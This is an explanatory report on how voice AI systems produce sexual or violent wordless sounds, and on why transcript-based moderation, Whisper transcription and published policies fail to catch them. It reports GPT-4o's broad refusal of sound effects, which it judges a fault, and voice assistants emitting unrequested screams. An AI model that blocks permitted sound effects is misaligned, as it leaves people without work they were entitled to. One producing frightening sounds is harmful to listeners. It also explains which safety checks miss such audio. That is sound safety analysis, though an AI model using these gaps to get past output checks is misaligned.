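# Sexual and violent nonverbal vocalizations in generated speech

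## The sounds and the systems that produce them

A nonverbal vocalization is a vocal sound without words, such as a laugh, cough, sob, gasp, moan or scream. Voice assistants such as ChatGPT produce these sounds along with speech, sometimes because a user asked and sometimes for no evident reason. Some of the sounds are sexual or violent. Developers have relied heavily on text-based software to keep sexual and violent material out of voice products, but that software has little to analyze when a sound has no words.

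In 2025, the technology news site Futurism described a recording in which ChatGPT explained a calculation about download speeds in a pleasant, relaxed voice. A crackle crept in and grew, and the voice ended in a furious screech, too distorted to follow easily. Another user complained of screams and then laughing noises. DailyAI's *ChatGPT Starts Speaking Like a Demon* (2025) covered the same complaints that April and cited a Wired reviewer who had earlier heard gasps from the voice mode. A text moderation classifier, a model that scores text for prohibited content, would have had no reason to block the written explanation of download speeds, because the text contained only harmless arithmetic.

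In *Strange sound in voice conversation*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes a voice that reads normally, then produces the sounds of an explosion, some rattling and a scream at a paragraph break. Forum posts are weak evidence of how often this happens and no evidence of its cause.

### Words, tone and wordless sound

A transcript of a spoken reply records the words but not the tone, so it will show a graphic description of torture but not that ordinary words were spoken in a sexual or threatening way. "I know where you live", for example, can be a neighbourly remark or a threat depending on the delivery. A moan or a scream may contain no words at all, and automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns audio into a written transcript, often omits such sounds or transcribes them as something harmless.

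A text check misses both tone and wordless sounds, but they need different remedies. Tone extends over a whole sentence and varies gradually from warm to suggestive. A scream has a beginning, an end and a name, so people can label examples of it and train a sound detector, a classifier that scores the audio signal for particular sounds.

*NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian et al., 2026) sorts nonverbal vocalizations into 45 types to test speech generators on them. It groups gasps and panting with breathing sounds, and sobs, wails and whimpers with crying. Moans, groans and grunts are classed as "emotional vocalizations". The list omits screams, which is odd given its length and limits what the benchmark can show about violent sounds. It also includes some types that are not clearly nonverbal. People usually whisper words, and exclamations such as "ah" and "oh" have conventional spellings and can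 appear in a transcript.

None of these labels is enough to tell whether a sound is sexual or violent. People moan with toothache and gasp at good news. A rule against all moaning would block a moan from toothache as well as a pornographic one, so any workable rule must also consider the conversation around the sound.

Gunshots and explosions are sound effects because no voice makes them. Xue and colleagues left out tags for non-vocal sounds such as clapping, and also tags that only set a style, such as "sarcastic". The distinction between vocal sounds and effects matters less to a safety team, because a text check misses a gunshot for the same reason it misses a scream. OpenAI mentioned the two together when it described a gap in GPT-4o's safeguards. Effects are therefore relevant here mostly where a single rule or detector covers both.

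### The chain and the single model

The older kind of voice system chains three models. Speech recognition turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech (TTS) system turns the reply into audio. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the original ChatGPT voice feature worked this way, and faults the design for slow, stilted responses and for losing information between the models. The design's large advantage for a safety team is that the whole reply can exist as text before any of it becomes audio, so a moderation classifier can check it first. A TTS system that only pronounces words should add little that isn't in the text.

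A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without having to convert speech to text and back. Usually, an encoder cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and gives each slice one or more codes from a fixed inventory. The model learns to predict the next code from the previous ones, as a text model predicts the next word, and a decoder turns the predicted codes back into a waveform. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, safeguards and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that generates audio with the same neural network it uses for text and images. The model answered spoken input in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as people reply in conversation.

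A sequence of these codes can represent a syllable, a breath or a shriek, and the model can produce a scream without first generating the word "scream". It learns such sounds from its training recordings. In *NonverbalTTS*, Borisov, Spirin and Diatlova (2025) point to Emilia, a collection of more than 101,000 hours of spontaneous speech, which is rich in nonverbal sounds that its text annotations omit. A model trained on such recordings learns that people make noises the accompanying text does not mention.

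In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice is out*, ChatGPT counts rapidly to 50, pausing midway for a breath. The user who tested it noted that the transcript did not show the pause. A moan could likewise occur in a spoken reply without appearing in the transcript.

OpenAI's newer voice model, GPT-Live, processes incoming sound while it generates its own, and chooses many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. Developers who build on it also receive transcripts and the text of its responses, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). That text is useful for moderation, but the missing breath suggests that it may not be a full record of the sound.

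SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's chained Standard voice on December 11, 2026, along with Advanced, its earlier single-model voice. Users won a reprieve for Standard in 2025 and are petitioning for another.

TTS with style controls lies between the chain and the single model. In some systems the user adds a tag for a laugh or a sigh to the text, and in others the user describes the delivery in a sentence. Xue and colleagues tested eight systems that take tags and seven that take descriptions. By their inventory, three of the eight had a tag for groaning, but none had one for moaning or screaming. Among research systems, Borisov and colleagues mention one that can produce crying and moaning, and *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression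 Control* (2026) describes written controls for yelling, crying and screaming, with recordings of 60 women as the source material. In all these cases the input at least contains a name or description of the sound, which a filter can look for.

However, the audio does not always contain the sound that a tag names. Xue and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each tagged sound occurred, and in the right place. In English, ElevenLabs, the only commercial system of the eight, succeeded in about 79% of trials, and the open system Higgs-Audio in about 41%. Google's own Gemini speech generators also sometimes added speech that was not in the text, or drew out a vocal sound for far too long. So even when a reply is written before it is spoken, text free of sexual or violent sounds does not guarantee audio free of them.

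### Where the safety checks sit

The usual safety stack has three layers: a check on the request, a refusal trained into the model, and a check on the output. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows what each layer worked on in 2024.

To check a request, the system transcribes the user's speech, scores the transcript with a moderation classifier, and blocks the reply if the request contains erotic or violent language. This check doesn't prevent sounds that nobody requested, because a harmless request, such as a question about download speeds, would pass.

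A model can be trained to refuse requests without relying on a transcript, and in principle that training can cover a moan as well as a sentence. However, OpenAI measured GPT-4o's refusals by converting written safety tests into speech and scoring a transcript of each answer. The audio answers scored 1.0 for avoiding unsafe content, compared with 0.99 for text. A reply that declined politely and then groaned could have received full marks, because the transcript might have omitted the groan. OpenAI acknowledged that generated audio may have properties, such as sound effects, that text does not capture. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system break its rules, is less prone to this problem because testers can hear the replies. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers.

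The output check also relied on text. A moderation classifier scored a transcript of the generated speech, and the system blocked certain high-severity categories. OpenAI also checked the sound itself, using a separate classifier that compared the voice with the approved voices as the audio was generated and stopped the output if it didn't match. The company built filters against music as well. Acoustic checks on live output were therefore feasible in 2024, but these were designed to detect unapproved voices and music, and a moan in an approved voice might not have triggered either.

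OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run on the newer model's inputs and outputs throughout the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI does not specify whether these checks work on transcripts, audio or both, so the 2024 arrangement may no longer hold.

A check on the audio itself can use either a sound detector or an audio-language model as judge, which is a general model that takes a clip and instructions and classifies whether the clip breaks a policy. The same measures describe the performance of both. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 generated replies contain a restricted moan. The detector flags 9 of those 10, and also 100 of the 9,990 harmless replies.

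- Recall, the share of restricted sounds that the detector catches, is 9/10, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless clips that it wrongly flags, is 100/9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 9/109, or about 8%.
- The slip-through rate, the share of generated replies that contain a restricted sound and reach the listener, is 1/10,000, or 0.01%, provided the product blocks every flagged reply in time.

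If a sound occurs in about 1 of every 1,000 clips, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 109 alarms per 10,000 clips, and about 100 of them will be false. A developer who reports only recall leaves out these false alarms, which are most of what users will notice.

### Why restrict the sounds, and who needs them

OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because it judged that such speech may be more evocative or harmful than the same content in text. It cited no measurements to support this judgement, which concerned speech rather than nonverbal sounds. The argument seems to apply at least as well to a moan, which has almost no content apart from its effect on the listener.

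Unexpected screams can also do harm simply by frightening people. In *Chat GPT Advance Voice Glitch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user recalls waking from a nightmare that included screams, asking ChatGPT what causes nightmares, and hearing the voice start to scream partway through its answer. The user briefly suspected a hallucination. Partly because teenagers also use these products, OpenAI trains GPT-Live to behave in age-appropriate ways and lets parents switch voice off.

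Developers do not all agree that the sounds are a fault. Elon Musk's xAI gave its Grok 3 model a voice mode that could moan and shout, sounds that other companies suppress as far as they can, according to heise online's *Grok 3 offers voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories*. One of its voices, labeled "unhinged", let out a 30-second scream in February 2025, according to TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point*, and the scream was part of what xAI was offering.

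Many of the uses are legitimate. Xue and colleagues call nonverbal vocalizations essential to human-like speech and count weak, unconvincing crying as a shortcoming to fix, so much research is working towards an ability that safety teams want to restrict. In Tom's Guide's *I spent the weekend with GPT-4o Advanced Voice*, a reviewer had the model tell a story about the first humans on Mars with sound effects. Game makers can already buy moans, grunts and screams. Wet Hot SFX's *Vox After Hours NSFW Voice Pack* offers more than five hours of adult audio for games and animation, under a licence that forbids its use in AI training. Radio drama needs screams, and an audiobook narrator may have to sob when the character does. In medical training, simulated patients who groan give student nurses better practice at recognizing pain.

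## What speech recognition writes down when it hears a moan, gasp or scream

A moderation classifier that works only from a transcript, as OpenAI's did when it checked GPT-4o's spoken replies in 2024, can detect a moan only if speech recognition writes something down for it. The evidence suggests that speech recognition either omits such sounds or transcribes them as misleading text. But almost all of that evidence comes from other wordless sounds, such as engines, wind and barking dogs, because researchers who test speech recognition on wordless audio usually remove human voices first.

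Most of the tests are of Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022 and that anyone can download. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open rival.

### Where the sound gets lost

Speech recognizers learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and most of those transcripts contain only words. If a recording has a moan between two sentences and its transcript has only the sentences, the recognizer learns to skip the moan. Some older collections mark a few nonverbal sounds. Borisov and colleagues note that the Switchboard collection of telephone calls marks laughter and throat-clearing, and that the Fisher collection also marks sighs.

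Whisper also learned to produce words for audio that contains none. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet without checking the transcripts by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) explains that silence, noise and music in these recordings could be paired with unrelated text, so the model learned to associate them with fluent sentences.

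Many products put a voice-activity detector in front of the recognizer. This small model finds the stretches of audio that contain speech and discards the rest, so a moan that it discards never reaches the recognizer. These detectors work well on noise. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) added various sounds before and after recorded speech, and found signs of invented text in 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts. Putting a popular detector called Silero in front of Whisper reduced the figure to 0.2%. It is less clear what a detector would do with a moan, which, like speech, comes from the vocal cords and has a pitch. A gasp usually has no pitch and is closer to noise, so it seems more likely to be discarded.

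If the sound does reach Whisper, the model's encoder turns the audio into a numerical representation. Its decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the audio and the tokens before it, so it is in effect a language model. Zolkepli explains that when the audio gives only weak evidence for any particular word, the decoder relies on which words usually follow one another in ordinary language and produces a plausible sentence.

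The decoder has to stop before its first word to leave the transcript empty, and recognizers are rarely trained to do that because the people who assemble speech collections usually trim the recordings to the stretches with speech. Testing on trimmed recordings also hides how often recognizers write words when there is no speech. Zolkepli ran Whisper on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and looked for obvious failures, such as words where a voice-activity detector found no speech. The failure rate was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio trimmed to speech, and 54.7% for AudioSet, a collection of untrimmed YouTube audio.

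Whisper has a safeguard against inventing text when nobody is speaking. For each segment, it estimates the probability that there is no speech. By default, it discards the text if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1, which means that the model gave its chosen tokens a probability of about 37% on average. Both conditions must hold, so Whisper keeps text it is confident about. For example, if it put the chance of no speech in a scream at 80% but gave the words "thank you" an average probability of 74%, it would keep the words. Aparin and colleagues found that invented text often has high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so it meets neither condition for removal. According to Zolkepli, some software for running Whisper at scale, such as vLLM, doesn't offer these thresholds.

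A vocalization can also be lost after recognition, when a service cleans up its transcript. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services in October 2023 and noticed that most deleted fillers such as "um" by default, though Amazon's did not. A service that does this might also delete an "uh" that was the only trace of a groan.

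### What ends up in the transcript

Speech recognition can produce an empty transcript, an interjection, an invented harmless phrase or, rarely, an invented harmful one. The table gives an example of each, with the verdict that a text moderation classifier would probably return. The verdicts are predictions because none of the studies ran such a classifier on its transcripts. Barański and colleagues obtained the interjection and the harmless phrase from non-speech sounds. The harmful phrase comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), in which Whisper added it to the words of a person describing a boy and an umbrella.

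| Result | Example | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript | (no text) | Allowed, as there is nothing to score |
| Interjection | "oh" | Allowed |
| Invented harmless phrase | "thanks for watching" | Allowed |
| Invented harmful phrase | "so he killed a number of people" | Possibly flagged for violence |

Even the last verdict would be of little use. If speech recognition transcribed a moan as that sentence, the classifier would block the reply for a killing that nobody mentioned, and it would do the same if the sound were a cough.

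When Whisper invents text, it often uses a few stock phrases. In the largest test by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" made up about 25% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10%, a result of training on video captions. "Oh" made up 1.8%.

It is also hard to tell from the text what sound caused it. Barański and colleagues shortened or extended 200 sound files to fixed lengths. At every length, fewer than a third of the invented transcripts matched the text that the original file had produced, so nobody can infer a moan from "thank you". Some transcripts do reflect the sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) lists a barking dog that Whisper transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog", although a rooster in the same list became "i'm the best". A scream may sometimes be transcribed as "ah",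 but that contains nothing for a moderation classifier to block either.

Whether a speech recognizer ignores a sound or writes a stray phrase seems to depend a good deal on the surrounding audio. When Barański and colleagues gave Whisper one-second clips of non-speech sound on their own, it produced text for 52% of them. When they added one second of sound to a spoken recording, they found signs of invented text in only 0.3% of the transcripts. The second figure is probably too low, since it counts only known stock phrases and repeated text. Even so, the large gap suggests that a brief moan at the end of a spoken reply will usually be left out of the transcript, while a reply that is only moaning is more likely to become "thank you".

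Harmful invented text is rare. Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview segments through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. About 40% of the segments came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest from a comparison group. Whisper added invented text to 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 transcripts affected across the two runs, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes, or about 59 of some 26,000 transcripts. The true number is likely to be higher, because the researchers could detect invented text only if it changed between runs.

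### Which sounds the researchers tested

No published test appears to report what a recognizer writes specifically for moans, gasps or screams. The table shows how close each study came to doing so. It includes one test of newer recognizers, from *Whisper-Aware LLM* by Xu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026). "Large-v3" is the version of Whisper that most researchers use.

| Study | Recognizer | Test audio | Result | Moans or screams? |
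|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper service, 2023 | 13,140 segments of interview speech | Invented text in 1.4% | Not a target of the test |
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 301,317 files of sound effects, noise and silence | Text for 40.3% | No, human voices removed |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 1,168 clips from FSD50K, a sound-effects collection | Words for 89.9% | No, voice-free clips only |
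| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Whisper large-v3 | 8,621 clips from FSD50K | Text for 21.4% | No, vocal clips removed |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 10,231 clips from FSD50K | 75.0% passed Whisper's safeguard | Screams and gasps, but no separate figure |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR, Fun-ASR | 1,000 clips of hum, wind and very faint speech | Text for 25.2%, 25.2% and 29.3% | None mentioned |

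Three of the studies ran the same model on clips from the same collection, but the share of clips that produced text ranged from 21% to 90%. The results differ partly because the studies chose different clips and partly because they counted differently. Zolkepli counted every clip for which Whisper produced words, apparently without applying a no-speech threshold. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted only text that remained after the threshold was applied. Their figure of 21.35% may be a copying error, because they give the same figure for a much smaller version of Whisper. They also found text for 44% of clips in a different collection, ESC-50, which includes a few human sounds, such as laughter and crying babies, but no moans or screams.

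The test by Aparin and colleagues is the most relevant here because its dataset, FSD50K, has labels for screams and gasps, and one version of the test included human sounds. Whisper's safeguard let through 75.0% of the clips in that version and 73.6% in a version without speech, music or human sounds. Those figures imply that it let through about 87% of the 1,104 clips found only in the first version. Some of those clips contained real speech, which should get through, so the 87% is not a reliable measure of how often screams do. Still, the results give no sign that Whisper recognizes screams as non-speech more readily than it does non-human sounds.

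The results of Xu and colleagues show that some newer recognizers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues thought the problem was specific to OpenAI. They had run the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable inventions. But they had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, which favoured the other services.

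Developers have made progress in reducing the text that speech recognition invents for wordless audio. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrained part of Whisper's decoder and cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80%. Zolkepli retrained the model on a mixture of wordless clips and spoken phrases, and the share of silent clips that produced words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%. But all of this work treats an empty transcript as the correct answer for a wordless sound. That is fine for meeting minutes, but a safety team that used to get a misleading record of a moan or scream now gets no record at all, and safety scores computed from transcripts miss the sound too.

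Training a recognizer to output nothing for non-speech sounds can make it miss real words. A version of Whisper adapted to Malay produced words for only 9.3% of the non-speech clips, the lowest rate in Zolkepli's comparison. However, it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, against 70% for large-v3, so a text check that relied on it would also miss more speech.

### Recognizers that write event tags

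A partial remedy is to train a recognizer to transcribe nonverbal sounds along with words, so that a transcript might read "I'm fine [gasp] really". A recognizer's internal state may also contain information that its transcript leaves out. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a recognizer's internal state and, for one collection of recordings, predicted with 84% accuracy whether the recognizer had invented text.

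A recognizer can only write tags that its training data contains, and few collections cover the sounds at issue. NonverbalTTS, the collection by Borisov and colleagues, has ten:

- breathing (3,612 examples)
- laughter (1,018)
- sniffing (388)
- coughing (233)
- throat-clearing (203)
- sighing (145)
- groaning (117)
- sneezing (16)
- snoring (13)
- grunting (7)

Borisov and colleagues' collection has no moans, screams, gasps or sobs. The reason seems to be the source material, since people rarely scream in interviews. Borisov and colleagues ran a sound detector over YouTube interviews and studio recordings of expressive speech, and kept the types of sound that turned up often enough. Three people then corrected each transcript, and a tag stayed if at least two of them agreed on it. The collection includes groans, but its test portion has none, so nobody can use it to measure how well a model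 handles them.

*NVV-Locator* (Cao et al., 2026) merged the labels of several collections into a list of 26 types. Gasps and moans each came from a single collection. The one with moans, MNV-17, is about eight hours of Mandarin that volunteers recorded for it. None of the collections had a label for screams, so *NVV-Locator* added one.

The most informative figures on accuracy are in *WESR* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Its 21 tags include screaming, shouting, sobbing and panting, but not moaning, groaning or gasping. The researchers collected 927 clips in English and Chinese from films, television dramas, podcasts and audiobooks. Trained annotators marked where each sound came among the words. The researchers then retrained three models, including Whisper, on 1,767 hours of tagged speech. Google's Gemini had written most of those tags,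 so the retrained models may have picked up some of its mistakes.

The researchers scored each tag with F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best F1 for screams was 30%, from a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. Gemini 3 Pro, given only instructions and two examples, scored 12%. These scores fit a test with only ten screams, in which case the best model would have found four and wrongly added 13 scream tags, while Gemini would have found two and wrongly added 21. With so few screams, one more or one fewer correct detection would change the score noticeably. The best score was 22% for sobbing and 38% for panting. Models did much better on longer stretches where the voice changes, scoring 67% for shouted speech and 75% for speech through tears.

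These scores somewhat understate how well the recognizer would work for moderation. A scream tag counts as correct only if it stands between the right two words, so a tag that is one word late counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though that error wouldn't matter to a safety team checking whether a reply contains a scream. Retraining also made the recognizer slightly worse at transcribing words, raising the Qwen model's word error rate on English speech from 7.2% to 8.6%.

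A reply with no words is also difficult to transcribe, because most tagged collections consist of speech with sounds in it. The annotation rules in *Xing-Audio-NVVASR* (2026) allow a recording without words to have a transcript made up only of tags. But the scheme has just six classes, including breathing, laughter and crying, and it requires a tag for every audible breath, however faint. Breathing tags will therefore appear in much ordinary speech, and they won't distinguish a sexual gasp from a pause for air.

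No published test appears to have examined whether a text moderation classifier can use such tags. A classifier trained on ordinary writing may ignore "[moan]" or treat it as a harmless stage direction. A simple rule could search the transcript for the tag instead, but with today's scream tags it would be wrong most of the time. In the count above, 13 of the best model's 17 scream tags were errors, even though the researchers had selected clips that were likely to contain vocal sounds. Screams are much rarer in ordinary conversation, so an even larger share of the tags would be false alarms there. Tags might be more useful to a language model given the whole conversation and a written policy. It could distinguish "[moan]" after a complaint about toothache from "[moan]" in a sexual exchange, which would not be possible with only an untagged transcript or a sound detector's alarm.

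## Deciding what to restrict: the published rules for voice models

Transcripts seldom record moans or screams, so a developer that wants to keep such sounds out of its product needs a rule that covers them and a way to enforce it without relying on transcripts. OpenAI has named the sounds at least twice. In August 2024 it acknowledged that it had not designed GPT-4o's safeguards for them, and by October 2025 its general rules for its models forbade them. OpenAI doesn't name the sounds in its later system cards, and neither do Google and Microsoft in the cards they published for their voice models in 2026.

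### Erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o treats erotic and violent speech as a separate risk from the content that the company already disallowed in text. The stated reason was that speech may be more evocative than writing, so OpenAI presumably barred GPT-4o from saying some things that ChatGPT could write. The card doesn't define "erotic" or "violent", or mention exceptions for fiction, news or medicine. In practice, a request counted as erotic or violent if OpenAI's existing moderation model flagged its transcript.

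OpenAI scored transcripts of both the request and the reply for other disallowed content, but for erotic and violent speech the card describes a check on the request alone. If a user asked for a bedtime story and the story turned erotic, the request would pass, and nothing the card describes under the erotic-speech rule would stop the reply. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but speed may be one reason. A system can check a request before the reply begins, whereas a check on live speech may have to cut the model off mid-sentence.

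The output check for other content might have stopped some erotic or violent replies, but probably not many. OpenAI's summary of its safeguards limits that check to "certain high-severity categories", which it doesn't list. An appendix gives test results for six categories that OpenAI calls higher severity:

- sexual content involving minors
- illegal sexual content
- extremist propaganda
- violent illicit acts
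- nonviolent illicit acts
- instructions for self-harm

If these were the only categories that led to a block, ordinary erotica and gruesome descriptions of accidents would have passed the output check. Elsewhere in the card, however, OpenAI describes the check more broadly, as blocking a reply when either transcript contains potentially harmful language.

In a footnote to the web version of the card, OpenAI says it did not design its safeguards against erotic and violent speech to cover nonverbal vocalizations or other sound effects, such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots. It adds that there is "some evidence" that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects more generally.

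The footnote describes what OpenAI designed the safeguards to do, but they may also have stopped some sounds they weren't designed to stop. A request that names an erotic sound contains erotic language, so the check on the request could block it. The safeguards are weakest against sounds that nobody requested, such as the scream in the answer about nightmares.

The "some evidence" is hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't describe it, or say how many requests it tried and what share GPT-4o refused. GPT-4o didn't always refuse, since the Tom's Guide reviewer who asked the same voice mode for a story about Mars got one with sound effects. A general reluctance to make sound effects would also be a crude safeguard, because it would affect a creaking door in a ghost story as much as a pornographic moan.

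OpenAI also published the card as a PDF with the same date, August 8, 2024. The PDF contains the same restriction and the same check on requests but lacks the footnote about moans and screams. The two versions also give different figures for some tests, so OpenAI evidently revised one without updating the other, and it is unclear which is later.

During the limited early trial of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all, as a precaution against reproducing copyrighted songs. The GPT-4o system card mentions no similar instruction about moaning or screaming.

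### The Model Spec's rule on noises

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the version dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to generate erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such content is appropriate. The rule applies to text, images and audio, and the example for audio is "erotic or violent visceral noises".

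This rule covers more than the GPT-4o restriction, since it includes wordless sounds and applies to everything the model generates, whether or not a user asked for it. It is more permissive about violence, because the Model Spec forbids only extreme gore, while the GPT-4o check was meant to block requests containing any violent language. A gunshot, one of the examples in the GPT-4o footnote, is not clearly a "visceral" noise.

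The Model Spec classes erotica and gore as "sensitive" content, which is acceptable in the right setting. It forbids only sexual content involving minors in every circumstance. A voice can sound like a child's even when the words don't mention age, so a rule for audio has to consider the voice as well as the sound it makes. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-Live, red teamers examined "child-coded voice" when testing the model, but the card doesn't specify whether this meant the user's voice or the model's.

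Under the October 2025 rule, the verdict on many sounds depends on the setting:

- A groan from a game character with a broken leg should be acceptable, because it is neither erotic nor extremely gory.
- A scream in a horror story is probably acceptable too. The context is artistic, and a scream alone hardly amounts to extreme gore.
- A moan performed to arouse the listener is what the rule forbids.
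- A furious screech during an explanation of download speeds, like the one Futurism described, is difficult to place. It depicts no gore, but no artistic purpose excuses it either.

The last case looks more like a malfunction than forbidden content. A developer relying only on a content rule might conclude that the screech was permitted, although it could frighten a listener more than a scream in a story they had chosen. A better rule for such cases might forbid loud or distressing sounds that the conversation gives no reason to expect.

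Under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions when a request has one reasonable reading that is acceptable and another that is not. This favours a game maker who asks for a groan, and a filter that blocks every request containing the word "groan" would fit the policy poorly.

The Model Spec is less helpful on where erotic sound begins. Its example is a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply is suggestive but omits the explicit details. A moan has no such details to omit. It can be shorter, quieter or less realistic, but the Model Spec doesn't indicate which of these changes would make it acceptable. A team labeling audio clips for a sound detector would have to decide for itself, and two teams applying the same rule could easily decide differently.

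The Model Spec lets a model translate, summarize or otherwise transform sensitive text that the user has supplied, provided the model adds no new sensitive material. It doesn't mention reading the text aloud. If reading aloud counts as a transformation, a model could recite an erotic passage from a user's own novel but couldn't add a moan that wasn't in the passage. To enforce this, a safety team would have to compare the audio with the script, since the audio alone wouldn't show whether a moan came from the user's text.

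The Model Spec also gives OpenAI a reason not to restrict sounds too widely. The rule on erotica and gore is in a section called "Stay in bounds". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it intended this section to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. By that standard, a model has no grounds for refusing to sneeze or gasp in surprise, and the general reluctance that OpenAI reported in GPT-4o would count as a fault.

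The Model Spec describes how models should behave but does not ensure that they do. Its rule on noises comes with no detector and no measured rate of compliance. OpenAI cautions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents guidance reorganized around five values, including minimizing harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor, so a reversal on sexual and violent noises seems unlikely. But OpenAI may not have kept the short parenthesis about noises, so that wording is best treated as its position in October 2025.

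### Later system cards

Sora 2 generates video with a synchronized soundtrack, so it can produce screams, moans and gunshots as well as speech. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that check the user's prompt and can block generation. After generation, safety models check the video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. One of these models is a "reasoning monitor" that OpenAI trained to judge whether content breaks its policies. It accepts more than one kind of input, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that includes sound. The card's heading for these checks refers to text and image moderation.

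OpenAI tested the checks on thousands of prompts written to produce unsafe videos, using a version of the model that complied with those prompts. The table shows the results for the two relevant kinds of content. It leaves out a separate test of sexual content that used a real person's likeness, in which the checks blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos.

| Content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
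|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The first column is recall, so the checks missed about 4% of the unsafe sexual videos and 5% of the violent ones. The second column implies false-positive rates of about 4% and 3%. These figures apply to the whole video, and OpenAI gives none for the soundtrack alone. If few of the test videos combined harmless images with sexual sounds, the checks could have missed all of those and still reached about 96% recall on sexual videos.

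The gap probably matters less for video than for a voice assistant. A scream in a violent scene usually comes with violent images, which a check of the frames can detect. A voice assistant produces no images, so if the transcript is empty, only the audio is left to check.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is a closer counterpart to GPT-4o's voice mode, since it takes in live speech and answers with generated audio. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), lists six kinds of harmful content that Google's policies aim to prevent. One is sexually explicit content, which would presumably include a pornographic moan. The list covers violence only in narrower forms, such as encouraging violence against people, which it classes as harassment. A violent scream doesn't encourage violence, so it doesn't clearly belong in any of the six categories. However, the list is not exhaustive,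 and the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for risks and safeguards, since Flash Live is based on that model.

Google DeepMind describes automated tests, evaluations by specialist human teams and a safety review before release, but the card contains no safety scores. It does report that the model, using its more thorough reasoning setting, scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 recordings that the card describes as including tests of sound recognition. That score reflects how well the model understands audio it receives and doesn't show how it controls the sounds it makes.

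Customers of Microsoft's MAI-Voice text-to-speech models supply the words and can also set the emotion. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), the first model strictly follows its transcript. If it always did, checking the script would be enough to prevent unwritten moans and screams, but some of the speech generators that Xue and colleagues tested did not keep to their scripts.

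Microsoft AI describes safeguards in detail only for voice cloning, in which the model imitates a voice from a short recording. Customers must apply for access and supply a recorded statement of consent from the person being imitated. For everything else, the card refers customers to Microsoft's terms and code of conduct. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), published two months later, describes the same procedure for cloning. It doesn't mention the code of conduct, but the code probably still applies on Microsoft's Azure speech service, which also offers this model.

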